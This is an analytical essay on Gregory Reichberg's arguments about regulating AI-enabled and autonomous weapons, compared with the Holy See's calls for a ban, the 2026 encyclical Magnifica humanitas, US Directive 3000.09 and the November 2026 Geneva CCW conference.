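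What human control requires depends on its purpose. If a reviewer is meant to catch errors, the army should measure how many they catch and give them information that doesn't come from the software they are checking. If the aim is to make someone answerable for the attack, a commander who approved the area and the rules beforehand may be enough. If the aim is to respect the dignity of the person killed, a human may have to decide on each killing, even if this makes mistakes more likely. One tired officer approving attacks can't be expected to serve all three purposes.

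Davidovic and Reichberg together lead a PRIO project that takes a similarly broad approach, *Ethical Risk Management for AI-Enabled Weapons*, which runs from January 2025 to June 2028. It starts from the assumption that one should examine the whole targeting process and the full life cycle of the AI tools used in it. It aims to produce risk-assessment tools for arms companies, procurement teams and others. The project is good evidence of what Reichberg is working on, but it doesn't show that he agrees with everything in Davidovic's articles.

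### Testing, training and wider talks

Reichberg proposes testing, training and broader arms-control talks as remedies. Militaries call the testing TEVV, for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Regan and Davidovic explain that verification checks whether a system meets its specifications, and validation checks whether those specifications serve the user's goals. A program that detects 99% of large tracked vehicles might pass verification but fail validation if the army needs it to tell tanks from bulldozers.

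Regan and Davidovic derive a duty to test from what they call *ius ante bellum*, or justice in preparing for war. A state must test an AI-enabled weapon rigorously before using it, and must develop it in a way that doesn't frighten rivals into skipping their own tests. They want testing to continue throughout a weapon's life, and parts of it to be repeated when the weapon moves to a new environment. They also want armies to introduce autonomy gradually and to compare each system with the alternatives, including a human doing the same job.

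Regan and Davidovic acknowledge that AI weapons tend to be brittle, failing outside the circumstances they were built for, and that the range of situations to test is "immense, if not infinite". This bears on Reichberg's question to Latiff about whether efforts to reduce the risks of deep learning will inevitably fail. If so, Reichberg says, the best course might be "simply to ban machine learning" in targeting. He doesn't answer the question, but his preference for regulation makes sense only if the answer is no. Regan and Davidovic's proposals give some reason for hope, since an army that can't test a weapon everywhere can still limit its use to places where it has done well.

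Reichberg agrees with Latiff that armies must invest seriously in training the people who use these weapons. The reporter who interviewed him for Katolsk.no paraphrases him as saying that AI systems can undermine users' critical judgment, so users need to understand the systems' limits.

He also wants arms-control talks to cover decision support, and considers the discussions in Geneva "overly narrow" because they concentrate on machine autonomy. *Artificial Intelligence in Military Planning and Operations* (Cole, Howard and colleagues, 2024), which Reichberg and Latiff co-wrote, likewise examines intelligence gathering and command as well as weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system itself. Reichberg is right that a treaty on autonomous weapons alone would not cover the 8 wrong attacks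 in the example above. But adding decision support would make an agreement harder to reach and to verify, because an inspector would have to examine how a headquarters uses its computers.

### Does Directive 3000.09 still stand?

Reichberg cites the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which he says "mandates a stringent review process", as evidence that the United States takes these risks seriously. The Congressional Research Service (2026) dates the original policy to November 2012 and the version he cites to January 2023. That version requires weapons to be understandable to trained operators and to have clear procedures for switching them on and off. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that it also keeps the rule that anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must do so with appropriate care and within the law of war. The rule doesn't mention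 designers, whom Reichberg and Syse include in their list of responsible people.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the policy every year. One of the memorandum's aims, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Peter Hegseth, to ask how he would handle the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited human judgment over the use of force.

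The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline was 3 September, so a new version may since have replaced the one that Reichberg praised. He warned that fear of losing an arms race could lead states to cut testing short, and the head of a Norwegian defence company told him that testing an advanced system can take more than eight years. Even if the 2023 rules remain mostly unchanged, the order to speed up deployment makes the directive weaker evidence of American caution than it was when Reichberg wrote.

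## Ban or regulation: Reichberg and the Holy See

Reichberg calls campaigns for a ban "increasingly quixotic" because he doubts that states will give up the weapons. He would rather people work on regulating how states develop and use them, through national rules and international agreements.

This argument from feasibility would be equally strong if the weapons were monstrous. In 1750 Britain was highly unlikely to give up the slave trade soon, but the trade was still wrong. Campaigns can also change what is feasible, as the campaign against the slave trade eventually did.

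Reichberg comes closer to a moral argument in his interview with Katolsk.no, where he said that the Church rejects any use of biological or nuclear weapons, "but AI can be used for good or evil". This argument works well against a ban on all military AI, which the Holy See isn't asking for, but less well against a ban on LAWS, because a treaty could forbid drones that hunt people and still allow systems that shoot down missiles.

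### Where Reichberg thinks states could agree

Reichberg's main hope is for agreement on safety. He thinks states could reach a consensus on it because every government wants to protect its own soldiers and citizens from unintended harm and to avoid starting a war by accident. He borrows a comparison from Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, who likened AI and cyber weapons to biological ones because they can all easily escape and harm friend and foe alike. He cites the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent for regulating such technologies. He didn't expect Russia to join negotiations, but he noted China's interest and wanted dialogue with India, Israel and Turkey, which are investing heavily in military AI.

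He also proposes that states should ideally keep computers out of command functions where an error would have unacceptable consequences, such as nuclear command and control. The case of the Soviet officer who caught the false alarm illustrates why. There has been some progress since he wrote. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement wasn't a treaty, and it falls short of his proposal, since a human can make the final decision after software has done most of the work leading up to it.

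Keeping computers out of nuclear command would also be a ban, though a narrow one, so Reichberg can't object to bans in general. He presumably thinks states will accept a ban if they give up little and it protects them from disaster.

Relying on safety is inadequate because the shared interest he describes is in protecting one's own side. A drone that never malfunctions and kills exactly the people its owner wants to kill is perfectly safe in this sense, even if they are civilians. An agreement on safety could prevent many accidents and still leave out much of what the Holy See objects to.

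### What the Holy See would ban

The Holy See has called for a ban for years, but its statements don't all describe the same one. In November 2018 its representative in Geneva urged the parties to the CCW to take the "courageous and enlightened decision of prohibiting LAWS", as Catholic News Agency reported. Crux's *Vatican official* (2018), a report on the same speech, gives the Red Cross's definition of these weapons and describes the landmine as the first of them, which would make for a very broad ban.

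The Holy See expressed its position in several ways in 2024. Merlo's *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) reports that in March Archbishop Ettore Balestrero stressed that humans must stay in control of decisions. In June Pope Francis asked the G7 leaders to reconsider developing and using LAWS and "ultimately ban their use". Rome Reports' *Pope denounces use of lethal autonomous weapons* also quotes him as saying that this starts with a commitment to "ever greater and proper human control", so he saw better control as a step towards a ban and not as a substitute for one. National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots* (2024) reports that in August Balestrero told the experts in Geneva that they urgently needed to produce a binding instrument, and called for an immediate moratorium on developing and using the weapons until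 they had one.

At the UN that year, the Holy See Mission backed the Secretary-General's call to prohibit LAWS "that function without human control or oversight". That ban is narrower, since it seems to allow a weapon with a supervisor who can veto its attacks. By October 2025, the Holy See Mission (2025) supported a treaty "prohibiting lethal autonomous weapon systems", without that qualification.

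Leo XIV (2026) issued the encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* in May. In paragraph 197 he asks for "the most rigorous ethical constraints" on AI in warfare. In paragraph 198, which USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026) quotes for American Catholics, he writes that it is "not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to machines. This moral prohibition leaves open what a treaty should contain. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) presented the encyclical as a call for regulation. On 30 October Leo more directly encouraged the states about to meet in Geneva to take "concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons" (quoted in Silverman, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, 2026).

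The Holy See's position paper for that meeting, dated 19 November, is the most exact. It calls for a moratorium on LAWS, "with a clear and specific prohibition on those that target human beings" or that can be expected to cause accidental human casualties, according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) explains that the moratorium would apply while states negotiate a treaty, which would prohibit those two kinds of weapon and regulate the rest. So the Holy See is not now asking for a permanent ban on all LAWS, and it may never have done so.

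The three wordings would have quite different effects on four of the weapons that people argue about:

| Weapon | Ban on all LAWS | Ban on LAWS without human control or oversight | Holy See's treaty proposal of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, firing at missiles while the crew supervises | Covers it, unless the word "lethal" leaves it out | Doesn't cover it | Probably regulates it |
| Harpy, searching an area for radars | Covers it | Covers it, unless choosing the area counts as control | Depends on whether people are likely to be near the radar |
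| Wood's anti-tank weapon, which nobody can stop after launch | Covers it | Covers it, unless planning counts as control | Unclear, because tanks have crews |
| The Ukrainian drones near Bakhmut | Covers them | Covers them, unless choosing the area counts as control | Prohibits them |

The tank is a hard case because anyone who sends a weapon to destroy tanks knows that it will kill their crews, even though the weapon is designed to detect vehicles. The Red Cross proposes a similar ban, but ICRC (2026) specifies weapons "designed or used to target humans directly", and the word "directly" suggests that an anti-tank weapon would be legal. The Holy See's sentence doesn't contain that word. If crews count as targets, the treaty would leave little to regulate except missile defence and attacks on unmanned equipment.

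The clause about accidental casualties is also strict. The laws of war allow an attack that is expected to kill some civilians, as long as the deaths wouldn't be excessive compared with the military advantage. The Holy See's wording includes no such comparison, so it would hold autonomous weapons to a higher standard than artillery. Some people will think that is right, but it makes it harder to persuade an army to accept the proposal when it could legally do the same damage with shells.

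It would be even harder to persuade states to accept the moratorium, because it would require them to stop at once and might cover automatic air defence. Covering air defence would be in some tension with paragraph 183 of the encyclical, where Leo acknowledges that AI "can enhance the defense and protection of civilians".

### How far the two agree

Leo sets out three requirements in paragraph 200. People must be able to trace decisions, so that someone remains accountable. Lethal force must stay under human control. States need a common framework to curb the arms race and protect civilians. Katolsk.no reports that Reichberg supports all three but does not quote him.

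They also agree about machines. Leo writes that moral judgment involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person, and so can't be a matter of calculation. According to InfoVaticana, the position paper adds that soldiers need uniquely human virtues to tell combatants from civilians and to judge whether an attack is proportionate. This is close to Reichberg and Syse's argument from prudence and has the same weakness. In October Leo said that "machines are tools, not persons", and warned that giving them legal personhood would obscure human responsibility. Reichberg and Syse started from the same premise in 2021.

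Reichberg and the Holy See are close even on decision support. PCh24.pl's *Stolica Apostolska podkreśla* (2026) reports a warning in the position paper that relying too much on automated assessments can weaken people's independent judgment, even under formal human oversight. Reichberg makes the same complaint about targeting software. A ban on LAWS would not address this problem, so the Holy See has as much reason as Reichberg to want rules that cover more than autonomous weapons.

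Reichberg and the Holy See may disagree about what counts as control. In its position paper, the Holy See calls for life-and-death decisions to stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control" (quoted in Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference*, 2026). Reichberg reportedly thinks control needn't be continuous. He might accept a commander who sets careful limits and then stops supervising the weapon, but it's hard to see how that commander's control is "self-aware" when the weapon kills someone an hour later.

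For a scholar of Aquinas, the encyclical's most controversial line is in paragraph 192, where Leo XIV calls just war theory "outdated". Reichberg thinks Leo is rejecting only the nineteenth-century idea of a "war of choice", and notes that Pius XII said much the same in 1944, and John XXIII in 1963. The text mostly supports this reading. In the sentence that calls the theory outdated, Leo also preserves "the right to self-defense in the strictest sense", with a footnote citing the Catechism's conditions for legitimate military defence. In paragraph 197 he appeals to the principle of last resort, which comes from just war theory.

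But in the footnote Leo also criticises people who stretch the right of defence to cover "preventive" attacks. He is therefore objecting to how governments use just war arguments now, as well as to a nineteenth-century doctrine. Reichberg partly accepts this, since he says that certain states still appeal to such arguments and that the encyclical rejects them. Cardinal Michael Czerny, presenting the encyclical in Sofia in November, said the Pope considers the theory superseded. InfoVaticana mentions no qualification like Reichberg's.

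### Do autonomous weapons make war likelier?

The Holy See's representative told the Conference on Disarmament in February that autonomous weapons were "dangerously lowering the threshold for conflict", according to Altieri (2026), in *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development*. Pope Leo writes that war is more "feasible" because these weapons are easy to deploy.

In Reichberg's summary, Latiff gives two arguments for the same conclusion. First, leaders who can fight without losing soldiers have less to fear from public opinion, so they will go to war more often. Second, technology that nobody fully understands may cause a misjudgment that starts a war by accident. Reichberg finds both arguments intuitively plausible, but he wants evidence, or at least a serious look at the counterarguments.

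Reichberg finds one counterargument in the work of Stephanie Carvin, who sees the pursuit of risk-free war as a mainly American habit that grew out of overconfidence after the First Gulf War. If she is right, the fascination with technology lowers the threshold for going to war, and the same weapons might not have that effect if Norway or Japan had them. That may be true of Norway, but it offers little reassurance if the countries with the most advanced weapons also have this habit.

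Nathan Leys, whom Reichberg quotes at more length, thinks autonomy could help leaders back out of a crisis. If an autonomous aircraft strays across a border and bombs something, the other government can treat the strike as a malfunction and decide not to retaliate. As Leys puts it, "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb." A country that loses an unmanned aircraft also has less reason to hit back, because destroyed machines "do not have grieving families". Leys adds that stealth bombers and remotely piloted drones already let the United States strike at little risk, so autonomy may not change much.

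Leys and Latiff could both be right, since autonomous weapons might cause more small clashes while making each one less likely to escalate. But a government that attacked on purpose could just as easily blame a malfunction, and the excuse itself is hard to reconcile with Reichberg's own view that humans are responsible for what their weapons do.

Reichberg doesn't claim that Leys wins the argument, and he adds a worry that Latiff hadn't mentioned, that a state may attack first if it fears that AI weapons will soon give a rival a decisive advantage. Regan and Davidovic think the speed of such weapons could make this fear worse. The Holy See's paper describes a related danger, that the algorithms of opposing forces could interact in unforeseen ways and cause rapid escalation.

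By the time of the 2026 interview, Reichberg had turned to the threshold for using force. Katolsk.no reports that he accepts that technology can lower it, but doesn't think this is always bad. His example is the Rwandan genocide of 1994. He says no country wanted to risk its own personnel, so "the threshold was simply too high". He then asks, "What if AI-enabled autonomous weapons had been used instead?"

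He is right that people can die because the threshold for using force is high. Belgium withdrew its troops from the UN force in Rwanda after ten of them were killed. But Rwanda is a poor case for autonomous weapons in particular. Many of the killers were militiamen and neighbours with machetes, living among the people they murdered, and a machine would have had great trouble telling killers from victims. Remotely piloted drones would have protected the intervening soldiers just as well while leaving the decisions to people. A lower threshold also helps anyone who wants to use force, including a government planning a massacre.

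The example is also a problem for Reichberg's reading of the encyclical. An army that crosses a border to stop a genocide isn't defending itself, so the intervention he has in mind doesn't obviously fit within "self-defense in the strictest sense". The older just war tradition can justify it much more easily.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's review conference was a good test of Reichberg's prediction. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the conference in detail. Løvold, of Lex International, clearly wanted a treaty.

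Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority of states then backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen wanted to do it in one year. But by Thursday evening, all the important parts of the text were in square brackets, which mark wording that states still dispute. One alternative to "negotiate" was "consider and formulate". On Friday afternoon a new draft suggested a "framework protocol", but nobody seemed to know what that meant.

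The majority made further concessions through the night. The protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the proposal was only to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", without settling whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three both had been removed, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold also blames the United States for helping to weaken the text.

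This supports Reichberg's doubts about a ban, since a government that won't agree to negotiate won't give up its weapons. But the result is nearly as bad for his alternative, regulation. The proposals in Geneva included restrictions as well as prohibitions, and one draft would mainly have clarified or codified existing law, which is fairly mild regulation. If the military powers' resistance makes a ban quixotic, it does the same to agreed regulation through the CCW. The last night is especially awkward for him, because the majority gave up nearly everything that looked like a ban and still didn't get a mandate to negotiate.

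Reichberg could reply that he never had much faith in this forum. He writes in the essay that the Geneva talks "have largely broken down" and that states must start new ones. The conference didn't test whether states would accept a narrow agreement on safety, or one that kept AI out of nuclear command, and either remains more likely to succeed than a general treaty. He also wants national regulation, which a state can adopt without the consent of others. But a government can loosen its own rules at any time, as the American order to speed up deployment suggests.

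### A treaty without the military powers

Løvold concludes that states that want rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. The obvious model is the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines, which Russia, China and the United States never joined. If a ban only has to bind the countries that want one, Russia's refusal to negotiate matters less, and Reichberg's argument is much weaker.

Such a treaty might also influence hesitant countries. Reichberg says some European governments would probably avoid proposing to buy autonomous weapons for fear of public outrage. He notes that a British strategy paper of 2022 used the term LAWS only once and otherwise used gentler phrases, such as "Human-Machine Teaming". A government this careful about its wording may well care about a treaty that condemns the weapons, even if it doesn't sign.

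But in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty. The Holy See Mission called the recent withdrawals a matter "of grave concern", and said the same concern applied to weapons without meaningful human control. Most members have stayed, but the withdrawals suggest that countries are most likely to abandon such a ban when a powerful neighbour outside it threatens them, which is when the ban would matter most. The temptation to leave would probably be greater with a ban on autonomous weapons, since armies expect to need them more than mines.

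A treaty like the Holy See's latest proposal would restrict these countries less than a ban on all LAWS, because they could keep autonomous missile defence and perhaps autonomous anti-tank weapons. It is therefore less quixotic than what the Holy See asked for in 2018. But a country that expects Russian infantry to cross its border may still want the drones that the treaty would forbid.
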